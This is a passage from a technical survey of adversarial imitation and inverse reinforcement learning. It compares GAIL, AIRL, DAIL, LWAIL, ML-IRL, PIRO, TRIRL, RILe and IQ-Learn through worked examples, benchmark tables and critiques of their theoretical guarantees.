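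A smaller difference in brightness is also harmful. If brightness is unrelated to behaviour, it adds a separate term to the log-odds, say −5. An improvement in behaviour that raises the log-odds from 0 to 1 would normally increase GAIL's reward by 0.62. With the brightness term, the same improvement raises the log-odds from −5 to −4 and the reward by only 0.011. AIRL's reward still increases by 1, but the extra −5 at every step gives the learner a strong reason to end the run.

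The most direct remedy is to remove the irrelevant detail or vary it at random in both sets of data. Blondé and colleagues list several methods that weaken the discriminator more generally, including noisy labels for the expert's data and a classifier that uses only random features of the input. These methods do not distinguish relevant details from irrelevant ones, so a weakened discriminator might still rely on brightness if that is the easiest difference to detect.

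The nearest large-scale evidence comes from Orsini and colleagues, who compared human demonstrations with those of trained policies on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. With human data, the discriminator worked better when it was smaller, learned more slowly and was more strongly regularised. They suggest that the discriminator overfits more easily to people's idiosyncrasies. The human demonstrators could also end a run whenever they liked, while the learner had to continue for 200 steps, so it often had to move at a different speed. This may explain why hiding the actions from the discriminator improved results with human data, although including them usually helped with data from trained policies.

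Positive-unlabelled learning also did well with human data. An ordinary discriminator treats all the learner's data as bad examples, but this approach assumes that some of it is already as good as the expert's, so training pushes the discriminator less towards finding tiny differences. It was the best regulariser on the two tasks with human data, while spectral normalisation was among the best on all the others. Two tasks are too few for a general recommendation, and neither experiment isolated a feature known to be irrelevant.

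### Old data in the replay buffer

GAIL can need up to 25 million interactions with the environment, partly because it discards its data after each policy update. DAC keeps old data in a replay buffer and uses it to train both the policy and the discriminator. This reduced the number of interactions about tenfold on average. However, the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies instead of its current one.

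In the one-decision task, suppose the expert and the current learner both take the first action 80% of the time, but that action makes up only 65% of the samples in the learner's buffer. The learner already matches the expert, so its policy should not change. But AIRL's reward is log(0.8/0.65) = 0.21 for the first action and log(0.2/0.35) = −0.56 for the second, which pushes the learner to take the first action more than 80% of the time.

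Importance weights would correct this by counting each entry in proportion to how often the current policy would produce it. Here the weights are 0.8/0.65 = 1.23 for the first action and 0.2/0.35 = 0.57 for the second. In a longer task, the correct weight is a ratio of two unknown occupancies, and estimating it can add a lot of noise. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out and found that the algorithm still worked well.

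Later tests support that choice. Orsini and colleagues got the best results when the discriminator used the largest possible buffer, and in most environments it was better never to delete anything. AdRIL relies on old data in the same way. The benefits of extra data and a steadier reward seem to outweigh the mismatch, at least in these simulations.

Adding the expert's data to the policy's buffer was less useful. Orsini and colleagues found only very small gains, and on the humanoid even one expert entry for every 256 from the learner hurt performance significantly. They suggest an overfitted discriminator gives the expert's entries too much reward. Expert bootstrapping combined a similar change with a different way of estimating values, which may explain its better results.

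### Half a million trained agents

In 2021, Orsini and colleagues tested more than 50 design choices on ten tasks and trained over 500,000 agents, by far the largest comparison of its kind at the time. Until then, researchers had usually tested one change at a time with other settings fixed, which made it hard to tell why one method beat another. The tasks included five with walking robots and three with a robotic hand, two of which had both human and artificial demonstrations. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from which the researchers kept every twentieth state-action pair.

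They drew the settings at random and compared the 95th percentile of performance for each option. This is roughly what someone could expect after trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best. The score averaged performance over the whole of training, so it favoured methods that learned quickly. Besides the results above, they found that:

- rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, but could help or harm depending on the task;
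- algorithms that reuse old data needed far fewer interactions than PPO, a widely used algorithm that mostly relies on fresh data;
- a simple discriminator with one hidden layer did at least as well as the specialised design from AIRL, although AIRL's design has a different purpose, which is to recover a transferable reward;
- AIRL's reward was best with artificial demonstrations, but GAIL's was best with human ones.

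Orsini and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference in rewards. With an optimal discriminator, AIRL's reward minimises the KL divergence from learner to expert, which is infinite if the learner visits a state that the expert never does. GAIL's reward minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is bounded. A bounded penalty may work better when the learner cannot match a human demonstrator exactly. They conclude that researchers who test only on artificial demonstrations may choose algorithms that perform badly on human ones.

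### Searching for a better reward formula

The formulas so far come from known divergences, but a formula with a good theoretical basis can still train badly. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* searches for a formula directly, starting from four existing ones. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, receives pairs of formulas with their scores and writes new ones as code. Each candidate trains a policy on a simplified version of Space Invaders, and its score is the Wasserstein distance between the policy's runs and the expert's. The best candidates become parents of the next generation. The search tested 200 candidates in three hours.

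The winning formula, called DAIL, is

r(x) = ½ sigmoid(x) (tanh(x) + 1)

where x is the logarithm of the density ratio ρ_E/ρ_π. The table compares it with the four starting formulas. FAIRL's reward, −x e^x, comes from the KL divergence from expert to learner.

| Log density ratio | GAIL | log D | AIRL | FAIRL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | −2.13 | −2 | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.31 | −1.31 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
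| 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.31 | −0.31 | 1 | −2.72 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.13 | −0.13 | 2 | −14.78 | 0.86 |

FAIRL's reward can explode when the expert visits a pair much more often than the learner. FAIRL did badly in this study and in the one by Orsini and colleagues, where capping extreme values helped considerably. DAIL's reward always stays between 0 and 1. For pairs with a log ratio near −2, which the researchers associate with random behaviour, DAIL's reward is less than 1% of its value at a perfect match, compared with 18% for GAIL.

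On the game used for the search, DAIL reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the normalised return by 12.5%. It also outperformed the starting formulas on two other games and on most measures for a set of simulated robots, although AIRL had a slightly higher median on the robots. The formula still worked with a policy algorithm that the search had not used.

The improvement depends on how the discriminator is regularised. With spectral normalisation, DAIL averaged 0.80 across the three games and GAIL averaged 0.32. With no regularisation, GAIL was slightly ahead, at 0.85 to 0.80. DAIL's reward is always positive, so it still favours long runs. This may account for some of its lead over AIRL on the games, where run lengths varied, but not for its lead over GAIL, whose reward is also positive. DAIL's reward formula does not correspond to any f-divergence, so the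 usual theory does not guarantee that optimising it brings the occupancies closer.

### Diffusion models and learned distances

Other recent work replaces the discriminator with a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct data from noisy copies. Its error tends to be smaller on data that resemble its training data, and a method can turn this error into a score for how expert-like a pair is. DiffAIL (Wang et al., 2024) does this with states and actions, while DIFO (Huang et al., 2024) uses only sequences of states.

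The Wasserstein distance avoids saturation but depends on a sensible distance between individual states, called the ground cost. As Zhu and colleagues stress, changing the ground cost can change which learner states count as good matches for which expert states. Even the units matter, because measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres makes it count a hundred times as much relative to the other coordinates.

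Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that the usual training method fixes the ground cost as straight-line distance. The adversarial form of the Wasserstein distance requires a Lipschitz function, and a gradient penalty measures that function's slope in straight-line distance. In a maze, two points on either side of a wall may be 10 centimetres apart in a straight line but 10 metres apart on foot. The learner then gets a good reward for standing on the wrong side of the wall. Zhu and colleagues describe an alternative that directly penalises pairs of points whenever the function changes between them by more than a chosen distance measure allows, but someone still has to choose that measure.

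Yang and colleagues learn the distance between states from data. Their method, LWAIL, first collects 10,000 pairs of consecutive states from random behaviour, 1% of the number of interactions it later uses for imitation. It uses these pairs to train a model that predicts how often an agent in one state will later visit another if it is heading for a given goal. The model describes each state with a list of numbers, called an embedding. States with similar futures should have similar embeddings, so the straight-line distance between embeddings reflects how the environment works. LWAIL then freezes the embedding and trains an ordinary Wasserstein discriminator on it.

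The researchers compared many methods using one demonstration and a million interactions. They averaged five runs per method and normalised the scores so that a good policy gets about 100:

| | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWAIL | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
| LWAIL without the embedding | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |
| DIFO | 98.5 | 78.6 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 92.5 |
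| DiffAIL | 95.5 | 33.4 | 133.9 | 80.6 | 85.8 |
| DAC, from states only | 109.5 | 61.5 | 45.3 | 113.4 | 82.4 |
| GAIL | 7.8 | −0.3 | 2.1 | −2.0 | 1.9 |

Much of the gap between GAIL and the diffusion methods probably comes from more efficient reinforcement learning, since GAIL often needs far more than a million interactions. The version of DAC tested is a fairer comparison. It uses an ordinary discriminator and has no access to the expert's actions, yet it averages only 3.4 points less than DiffAIL, which has access to them.

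The evidence for LWAIL's embedding is more direct, because the researchers removed it and changed nothing else. The embedding made a large difference on Walker2d and Ant but almost none on Hopper. In a medium-sized maze, small random changes to the starting state reduced the score from 118 to −17 without the embedding, but only from 145 to 143 with it.

The same embedding lowered the average score of WDAIL, an earlier Wasserstein method, from 89.9 to 53.0 on the four robots. The theoretical argument for the embedding assumes that actions have nearly predictable results. LWAIL tolerated moderate noise in its actions, but strong noise cut its average score roughly in half.

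### How many demonstrations does an estimate need?

Even a perfect discriminator can only compare the learner with the demonstrations it has. Suppose the expert visits K different state-action pairs, and we estimate its occupancy measure by averaging over n independent demonstrations. For a pair with true occupancy ρ, the typical error is at most √(ρ/n). Adding up the errors over all pairs gives

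expected L1 error ≤ √(K/n)

With K = 1,000 state-action pairs, an error of 0.1 could require n = 100,000 demonstrations, and halving the error requires four times as many. A learner that matches the estimated occupancy as closely as possible is, on average, within 2√(K/n) of the expert's true occupancy, so the expected gap between their returns is at most 2R_max√(K/n)/(1−γ).

This 1/√n rate looks worse than that of behavioural cloning, whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the expert is deterministic and the conditions given by Foster and colleagues hold. Yet adversarial methods often do well with very few demonstrations. There are several ways to reduce the data they need, or to explain why they need less than this bound suggests.

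**Restricting the reward.** If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner needs to estimate only the feature averages. If the feature and weight vectors each have length at most 1, the expected error in the worst-case return is at most 1/√n per step, however many states there are. As before, the guarantee covers only rewards of this form. At the other extreme, a Wasserstein distance allows every Lipschitz reward. If the data fill a space of d dimensions, with d at least 3, the estimation error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data. Real demonstrations usually occupy fewer dimensions than the full state space, so much less data may be enough in practice.

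**Using known transitions.** A smarter estimator can help if the expert is deterministic and the transition probabilities are known. Rajaraman and others used this idea in 2020:

1. Use half the demonstrations to record the expert's action in every state they contain.
2. Calculate exactly how often the expert follows paths that stay within those states.
3. Use the other half to estimate only the remaining paths.

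As the number of demonstrations n grows, the remaining paths become rarer, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In a task with 100 states, 10 steps and 20,000 demonstrations, simple averaging gives an error of up to 0.071 in the distribution of states at any one step, while this estimator lowers that limit to 0.019. With few demonstrations, most paths may still include an unknown state, and the gain is small.

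A learner can also find the right policy from a poor estimate in tasks where mistakes are obvious. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) analyses tasks in which one action keeps the agent in good states and any other action sends it to bad states for the rest of the run. Suppose a run starts in X or Y with equal probability. The right action leads to G1 or G2 with equal probability, and any other action leads into a ditch. If the only demonstration starts in X and ends in G1, using it to estimate where the expert ends up gives an L1 error of 1, out of a maximum of 2.

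If the learner takes the right action with overall probability q, it reaches G1 and G2 with probability q/2 each and the ditch with probability 1 − q. Its distance from the demonstration is

(1 − q/2) + q/2 + (1 − q) = 2 − q

The distance is smallest when q = 1, so the learner should take the right action in both X and Y. Cloning would have no information about Y, which the demonstration never visits. The argument works because moving probability out of the ditch always reduces the distance by at least as much as the move could increase it elsewhere. Tasks such as walking, where most mistakes lead to a fall, plausibly have a similar structure. If the learner could instead choose between G1 and G2, matching this demonstration would send it to G1 every time, although the expert reaches G2 in half of its runs.

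## Can the reward and the policy work toward one objective?

Collaborative methods train the reward and the policy to improve the same measure of fit, usually the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. This measure matches the adversarial gap when the policy is a full best response to the reward, but the two differ otherwise.

### The gap as a likelihood

Let π_r be the softmax policy for a reward r, and V_r its soft value function. The soft value equations give

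log π_r(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V_r(s′) − V_r(s)

When we average both sides over the expert's occupancy measure, the V terms cancel except at the starting state s₀, as they did for CoPT-AIL's initial reward:

E_E[log π_r] = E_E[r] − (1−γ) E[V_r(s₀)]

The left side is the expert's average log-likelihood under π_r. On the right, (1−γ) E[V_r(s₀)] is the maximum of E_π[r] + H(π) over all policies, so the right side equals −G(r), where G is the dual function of the imitation game. Minimising G is therefore the same problem as maximising the likelihood, whether or not the expert follows a softmax policy. With a limited number of recorded runs in a random environment, the identity holds only approximately, because the recorded next states only approximate P.

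In the one-decision task, the expert takes the first action with probability 0.8. Let d be the first action's reward minus the second's. Then π_r takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and, if the second action's reward is zero,

G(d) = log(1 + e^d) − 0.8d

The slope of G is the learner's probability of the first action minus 0.8. The table shows gradient descent on G with a step size of 4.

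| Updates | Reward difference d | Probability of first action | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.6931 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 0.769 | 0.5033 |
| 2 | 1.326 | 0.790 | 0.5007 |
| 3 | 1.365 | 0.797 | 0.5004 |
| Limit | 1.386 | 0.800 | 0.5004 |

The reward difference converges to log 4, and G converges to the entropy of the expert's choice, about 0.50 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). No policy can give the expert's actions a higher average log-likelihood than −0.50, because the expert's own choices are random.

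If the policy is not a best response, the gap and the likelihood differ. Applying the same identity to the learner's occupancy measure gives

E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) = E_E[log π_r] + E_π[KL(π‖π_r)]

The left side, which is the gap that the reward player widens, exceeds the likelihood by the KL divergence from the current policy to the best response, averaged over the states the current policy visits. The reward player can therefore widen the gap without improving the reward, by moving the best response further from a policy that hasn't yet reached it.

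Suppose d is 2, but the learner still takes each action half the time. The best response would take the first action 88% of the time, more often than the expert does, so d should fall. But the learner takes it less often than the expert, so the adversarial update raises d. Raising d from 2 to 3 increases the gap from −0.09 to 0.21, while the log-likelihood falls from −0.53 to −0.65.

Behavioural cloning also maximises this likelihood, but without a reward. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is the softmax policy for the reward log π(a|s). So if the reward can be any function of state and action, maximising the exact likelihood selects the same policy as cloning. IRL can do better than cloning from limited data only if something restricts the reward. For example, if the reward depends only on the state, the policy's actions in different states are not independent, because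 the policy must reach the same valuable states from all of them.

### Maximum-likelihood IRL

Zeng and others turned the identity into an algorithm in 2022. Their maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL) is a two-level problem:

- the upper level chooses the reward parameters that maximise the expert's log-likelihood under π_r;
- the lower level finds π_r, the policy that maximises return plus entropy for that reward.

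The gradient of the upper level is the expert's average reward gradient minus that of π_r. Computing it exactly would require solving the lower level at every step, as dual ascent does. ML-IRL instead performs one round of soft policy iteration, which estimates the current policy's soft Q-values and replaces the policy with their softmax. It then takes one gradient step on the reward.

In the A/B example, suppose the policy starts with a 0.5 probability of staying, all rewards start at zero, and the reward step size is 1. In the single-loop version, the probability of staying after each round is 0.757, 0.863, 0.765, 0.818 and 0.797. Dual ascent with the same starting rewards and step size gave 0.835, 0.783 and 0.804. The single-loop version swings more widely at first because its policy lags behind the reward, but each round takes far less computation.

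Smaller reward steps give the policy more time to catch up. Chen and colleagues report that Zeng and others use smaller steps when more iterations are planned, and that their method reaches the best possible likelihood if the reward is linear. Chen and colleagues object that this does not guarantee an improvement at every step.

ML-IRL is closer to GAIL than the label "non-adversarial" implies. In both methods, the policy is trained to maximise return under the current reward, and each reward update raises the reward on the expert's data and lowers it on the learner's. ML-IRL keeps one reward and changes it slowly while the policy takes large steps towards a best response. GAIL's discriminator estimates the current density ratio, and its policy takes small steps. The reward and the policy in ML-IRL share an objective only to the extent that the policy stays close to a best response as the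 reward changes.

An offline version from 2023 learns a model of the transitions from recorded data and trains the policy inside that model, without access to the environment. The model can be badly wrong where data are sparse, so the policy updates are conservative.

### Penalising departures from the previous policy

Arenz and Neumann start from a different objective, the KL divergence from the learner's occupancy measure to the expert's. An adversarial method that minimises it uses the reward log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which is valid only near the current policy. Arenz and Neumann fix the policy that supplied the discriminator's data, call it π̃, and use the reward

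r(s,a) = log(ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π̃(s,a)) + log π̃(a|s)

They then find a new policy that maximises the return from this reward plus the policy's entropy. Together, the entropy bonus and the log π̃ term equal a penalty of KL(π‖π̃) for departing from the previous policy. The reward no longer depends on the policy being trained, so they argue that any improvement on this objective brings the learner closer to the expert, however large the policy update. Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method, similarly builds a bound that is exact at the current solution, improves the bound, and repeats.

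In the one-decision task, if π̃ takes each action half the time, the reward is log(0.8/0.5) + log 0.5 = log 0.8 for the first action and log 0.2 for the second. The softmax policy for these rewards matches the expert after one update, whereas fully optimising GAIL's reward in this task made the learner alternate between the two actions.

In longer tasks, however, the argument holds only with a larger penalty than the one in their formula. A change in policy also changes which states the learner reaches, so the penalty must sum the discounted KL divergences along the whole run to bound the resulting change in occupancy. Arenz and Neumann average them instead, which makes the penalty only 1−γ times as large.

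This matters in the A/B example if the learner starts at a 0.5 probability of staying. The policy that fully optimises the published objective stays with probability 0.9995, which raises the KL divergence to the expert from 0.115 to about 1.2. If we multiply the penalty by 1/(1−γ) = 10, the new policy stays with probability 0.57 and the divergence falls from 0.115 to 0.085. The guarantee then holds for every improvement, but the heavier penalty makes the best update small. With γ = 0.99, the required factor is 100. The approach removes the need to choose a step size for the policy, but it doesn't make large steps safe.

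Arenz and Neumann also show that AIRL optimises their non-adversarial objective. The log-odds of AIRL's discriminator are f(s,a) − log π(a|s), where f is a learned function that equals the reward above when the discriminator is optimal. This clarifies what AIRL learns, because its earlier justification as maximum causal entropy IRL holds only once the learner matches the expert. But AIRL uses the smaller penalty, so it still needs cautious policy updates in long tasks.

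Arenz and Neumann's reward remains useful after training ends. When the learner matches the expert, log(ρ_E/ρ_π) is zero everywhere and carries no information, but their reward equals log π_E(a|s), and optimising it reproduces the expert.

Arenz and Neumann's own algorithm, O-NAIL, trains from demonstrations alone. On the simulated Half-Cheetah, it worked best with 10,000 policy updates per round, whereas the adversarial method ValueDICE worked best with one. O-NAIL appeared to score higher than ValueDICE on four simulated robots, but Arenz and Neumann caution that the experiment was not meant to show a practical advantage. Both algorithms started from a policy trained to copy the expert, which is easier than starting from a random one.

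### Limiting changes to the reward

Trust region reward optimisation (TRRO), the theoretical framework of Chen and colleagues, applies the idea of a trust region to the reward instead of the policy. It assumes that the policy is fully optimal for the current reward. The log-likelihood of a new reward is hard to compute, because it requires the new reward's best response. TRRO therefore uses a surrogate that keeps the old policy:

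surrogate(r_new) = E_E[r_new] − E_π_old[r_new] − H(π_old)

At the old reward, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the log-likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions and bounded rewards, the log-likelihood of the new reward is at least the surrogate minus Cε, where ε is the largest change in reward for any state-action pair, and C is a constant that depends on γ, the number of actions and the largest possible reward. TRRO chooses the reward that maximises this lower bound, trains the policy to optimality, and repeats. Since the bound is exact at the old reward, the likelihood cannot fall.

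This guarantee is true, but it does not ensure any progress. In Chen and colleagues' units, which leave out the factor 1−γ, changing every reward by at most ε can raise the surrogate by at most 2ε/(1−γ). The penalty coefficient C is always larger than 2/(1−γ), so the lower bound is highest when the reward does not change. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the surrogate can rise by at most 20ε, while the penalty is about 111,000ε. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that the procedure can get stuck if the old reward is a local maximum of the bound, but with their constant the old reward is always a local maximum.

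The problem arises because the penalty grows in proportion to the change. TRPO, the method that inspired TRRO, penalises the KL divergence between policies. This is roughly quadratic for small changes, so the gain from a small enough step always exceeds the penalty. A quadratic penalty would also work in the one-decision task. The second derivative of G never exceeds ¼ there, so the likelihood is at least the surrogate minus (change in d)²/8. Maximising this bound gives gradient descent with a step size of 4, as in the earlier table, where G fell at every step.

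The practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), departs from the theorem. It replaces C with a much smaller coefficient μ, and measures the change in reward as the square root of the sum of squared changes over sampled state-action pairs. μ rises when the reward changes much more than a target amount, and falls when it changes much less. PIRO trains the policy with several rounds of soft actor-critic, a standard entropy-regularised algorithm, instead of optimising it fully. With one policy round, one reward step and μ = 0, PIRO becomes ML-IRL.

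Chen and colleagues tested PIRO on nine simulated tasks, with five runs per method. The learner had one expert trajectory per task, except for turning a pen with a robotic hand, where it had ten. The table gives average returns.

| | Expert | GAIL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5926 | 997 | 5383 | 5967 |
| Humanoid | 5501 | 508 | 5573 | 5955 |
| Walker2d | 5525 | 4158 | 4795 | 5644 |
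| Hopper | 3633 | 3536 | 3316 | 3362 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12266 | 1299 | 11873 | 12587 |
| Ant in a small maze | 35.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 26.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Pen | 1063 | −9 | −251 | 254 |

ML-IRL is the most useful comparison because it is so similar to PIRO. On the first five tasks, PIRO scores between 1% and 18% higher than ML-IRL, so the limit on reward changes does not explain most of PIRO's lead over GAIL there. PIRO's lead over ML-IRL is much larger on the mazes and the pen, although PIRO still scores far below the expert on the medium maze and the pen.

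The weak results for the adversarial methods are harder to interpret. AIRL, for example, averaged 73 on Walker2d, where even behavioural cloning reached 384. But Chen and colleagues kept each method's existing hyperparameters and gave all the methods the same batch size and number of training steps, which may not suit an algorithm that normally needs more interaction. PIRO was also slower, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

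PIRO's learning curves were steadier than those of most other methods, though they still fluctuated in the mazes. Its performance depended little on the target size of the reward change or the rule for adjusting μ. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that stability also depends on the policy optimiser, and that PIRO's reward updates need fresh data from the current policy.

### Correcting the reward to fit the policy

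TRIRL, the algorithm of Diwan and colleagues, addresses the same difficulty by instead correcting the reward to fit a policy updated by only a limited step.

TRIRL maximises entropy minus β times the KL divergence from the learner's occupancy measure to the expert's. A large β makes matching the expert more important than being random. Each round starts with a reward r and its softmax policy π_old, and has four steps:

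1. Estimate log(ρ_E/ρ_π_old) by training a discriminator.
2. Form a provisional reward, r̃ = (1−ε) r + εβ log(ρ_E/ρ_π_old).
3. Find the best policy for r̃ within a trust region around π_old.
4. Replace r̃ with a corrected reward, computed by the same formula but with the smaller step ε/(1+η).

The number η measures how strongly the trust region keeps the policy close to π_old. It is the weight on KL(π‖π_old) that would produce the same policy if a penalty replaced the limit.

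The second step updates the reward in function space, changing the reward's value at each state-action pair directly instead of following the gradient of a network's parameters. Arenz and others had earlier found this far more efficient, but only in problems where they could calculate the best policy and the density ratio exactly.

The correction in the last step follows from a short calculation. Maximising return plus entropy minus η KL(π‖π_old) is equivalent to ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with the reward

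(r̃ + η log π_old)/(1+η)

Because π_old is the softmax policy for r, log π_old equals r plus a reward-shaping term, which does not affect the best policy. Replacing log π_old with r and substituting the definition of r̃ gives

(1 − ε/(1+η)) r + (ε/(1+η)) β log(ρ_E/ρ_π_old)

which is the corrected reward. The policy from the trust-region step is therefore fully optimal for this reward, even though the algorithm searched only near π_old. The next round can start from a matched pair of reward and policy without solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

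In the one-decision task, let β = 10, ε = 0.5 and η = 9, and start with equal rewards. The provisional reward difference is 6.93, for which the best policy would take the first action 99.9% of the time. The trust region keeps the learner at 66.7%, and the corrected step of 0.05 gives a reward difference of 0.693, which is exactly the difference a softmax policy needs to take the first action 66.7% of the time. In the next two rounds, the learner takes the first action 73.2% and then 75.9% of the time. It converges to 77.9% instead of 80% because the objective also rewards entropy. With β = 1,000, the limit would be 79.98%, but the trust region would have to be stronger.

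Without a trust region, the same rewards would send the learner to 99.9% in the first round and almost to zero in the next. The policy is optimal for its reward in both rounds, so that optimality is not enough to ensure progress. Diwan and colleagues prove that the reward update points in a direction that improves the dual objective, but this guarantees an improvement only if the step is small enough. They acknowledge that a very loose trust region could prevent convergence and that a very tight one could make training prohibitively slow.

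In practice, TRIRL departs from the theorem in several ways. With continuous states, the discriminator only estimates the density ratio, and PPO only approximates the best policy in the trust region. TRIRL's main version also limits the policy change separately in each state, so each state has its own η. It uses the largest η in the batch for the correction, which is cautious but means the policy is no longer exactly optimal for the corrected reward. Each corrected reward also depends on all previous discriminators, so the algorithm stores roughly the last 100 and trains a network to approximate the contribution of the older ones.

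Diwan and colleagues tested imitation with TRIRL in simulation on five standard robots, a four-legged robot called Go2, and a humanoid called G1, which had to walk and run. They ran each method with 20 random seeds. Most tasks had 30 demonstrations from a trained policy. G1 instead had about 35 motion-capture recordings of people walking and 9 of people running, and these recordings did not include actions.

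The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the runs, and are scaled so that the expert gets about 1. AMP is a GAIL variant with a squared loss, NEAR uses a fixed reward learned from the demonstrations, and LSIQ learns a value function instead of a separate reward.

| Method | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|
| TRIRL, main version | 0.788 |
| TRIRL with a KL penalty | 0.629 |
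| GAIL | 0.330 |
| LSIQ | 0.180 |
| AIRL | 0.169 |
| AMP | 0.117 |
| NEAR | 0.099 |

TRIRL scores 2.4 times as high as GAIL, the best of the other methods in this comparison. The version with a KL penalty follows the theorem more closely because it chooses η directly, but it did poorly on the G1 tasks, where the penalty restrained the policy too weakly.

The 2.4-fold figure excludes successor feature matching (SFM), a non-adversarial method that Diwan and colleagues tested separately on the five standard robots. TRIRL averaged 0.90 on those tasks, about 1.4 times the 0.64 averaged by SFM, its strongest competitor there. SFM scored slightly higher than TRIRL on Half-Cheetah.

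The ablations give better evidence about why TRIRL works. GAIL with the same trust-region method did poorly, so the trust region alone does not explain the gain. A version that combined the stored discriminators without correcting the reward also did poorly, so the extra memory is not the explanation either. A version that corrected the reward but stored only one discriminator still outperformed GAIL on the three robots in that test.

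TRIRL also performs well with a nearly perfect discriminator, which usually makes GAIL fail. On Ant, its performance stayed high whether the discriminator took one gradient step for every ten policy steps or twenty for every policy step. The discriminator's output enters TRIRL's reward gradually, through a small corrected step, and a more accurate density ratio makes that step more accurate. Varying ε from 0.01 to 0.99 changed the average score by less than 0.1 on each of three robots.

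Better stability takes moderately more computation. With 100 stored discriminators, the KL-penalty and main versions both took longer than GAIL, and one test on Ant took 82 seconds per million steps, compared with 51 for GAIL. Diwan and colleagues also trained new policies on the learned rewards, which is a stricter test of IRL than imitation.

### A trainer that chooses the rewards

Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024), in *RILe*, propose a more literal kind of cooperation. They compare their method to a parent adapting to a child's progress. A student learns to act by reinforcement learning. A second reinforcement learner, the trainer, observes the student's state and action and gives it a reward between −1 and 1. A discriminator, trained as in GAIL, scores how closely the student's behaviour resembles the expert's.

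The trainer's own reward is

exp(−|2D(s,a) − 1 − x|)

where x is the number it gives the student. (The paper's main formula omits the minus sign, but its comparison of different trainer rewards includes it.) Albaba and colleagues argue that the trainer can learn to account for the long-term effects of its rewards, for instance by encouraging a step that does not resemble the expert's behaviour but leads towards it.

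The formula does not support this argument. The trainer's reward reaches its maximum of 1 when x equals the rescaled discriminator output, 2D − 1, and the trainer can choose this value in every state. Doing so is therefore its best strategy now and in the future, however the student responds. With a perfect trainer, RILe would become an adversarial method with the reward 2D − 1.

A trainer that received D itself as its reward would share the student's goal, since both would benefit from more expert-like behaviour. Albaba and colleagues considered this option but found this reward hard to learn from, because the trainer gets the same immediate reward whether it rewards or penalizes the student. Of the six trainer rewards they compared, the formula above gave the best final performance.

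RILe still did well in experiments. On seven tasks in which simulated robots imitated human motion-capture data, it averaged 767 out of 1,000, compared with 551 for GAIL. The largest difference was on humanoid walking, where RILe scored 831 and GAIL 181. When both methods used a diffusion-based discriminator, RILe scored higher on five of the seven tasks but much lower on the other two. On four standard robots learning from trained experts, RILe beat GAIL on three and lost on Walker2d.

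These gains could come from several sources. RILe's reward is bounded, and the trainer's gradual learning smooths changes in the discriminator. In a maze, the trainer's reward moved from one region to another as the student progressed, which Albaba and colleagues interpret as a curriculum, but a lagging or exploring trainer could produce a similar pattern. Giving the student 2D − 1 directly as its reward would help separate these explanations, but the main comparisons omit this test. The changing reward also makes training harder to stabilise. Albaba and colleagues freeze the trainer so that the student's policy can settle, which stops the reward from adapting further, and they note that the discriminator overfits quickly.

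The ranking game that Sikchi and others proposed in 2022 changes the reward player's objective. The reward player learns a reward that ranks behaviours correctly, with the expert's above the learner's, and the policy player maximises that reward. The rankings can also include people's preferences between other recorded behaviours, which standard IRL cannot use. Sikchi and others treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first, anticipating the follower's response. Either player can lead.

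Choosing a leader changes the timing of the updates, since the follower is supposed to reach its best response before the leader moves again, but it doesn't give the players a common objective. The reward player is trained to satisfy the rankings, while the policy player is trained to get a high return, which eventually makes the learner's behaviour hard to rank below the expert's. ML-IRL has the same order, with the reward as leader, but its leader chooses the reward whose best response best explains the demonstrations. The policy's progress towards that best response directly improves the estimate of the reward player's gradient, so the two updates support each other even though the policy never maximises the likelihood.

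## Can a single value function replace the two players?

In ML-IRL, the policy has to be updated as the reward changes, and it can lag behind. When there are only a few actions, this lag is avoidable because the softmax formula gives the optimal policy once the soft value function Q is known. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains Q alone, without a separate reward and policy.

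### Searching over Q instead of rewards

The soft value equations normally start from a reward and solve for Q. IQ-Learn uses them in the other direction. Take any function Q, compute V_Q(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), and define

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V_Q(s′)

Q satisfies the soft value equations for r_Q by construction, so the softmax of Q is the optimal policy for that reward. Each reward corresponds to exactly one Q, so searching over Q covers the same possibilities as searching over rewards. In the A/B example, Q-values of 1.39 for staying and 0 for leaving give V(A) = 1.61, so the reward for staying is −0.06, as we found earlier.

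Substituting r_Q into the regularised IRL problem removes the inner search for a best policy, because the value of that search is (1−γ) E[V_Q(s₀)]. What remains is a single function to maximise:

J(Q) = E_E[φ(r_Q(s,a))] − (1−γ) E[V_Q(s₀)]

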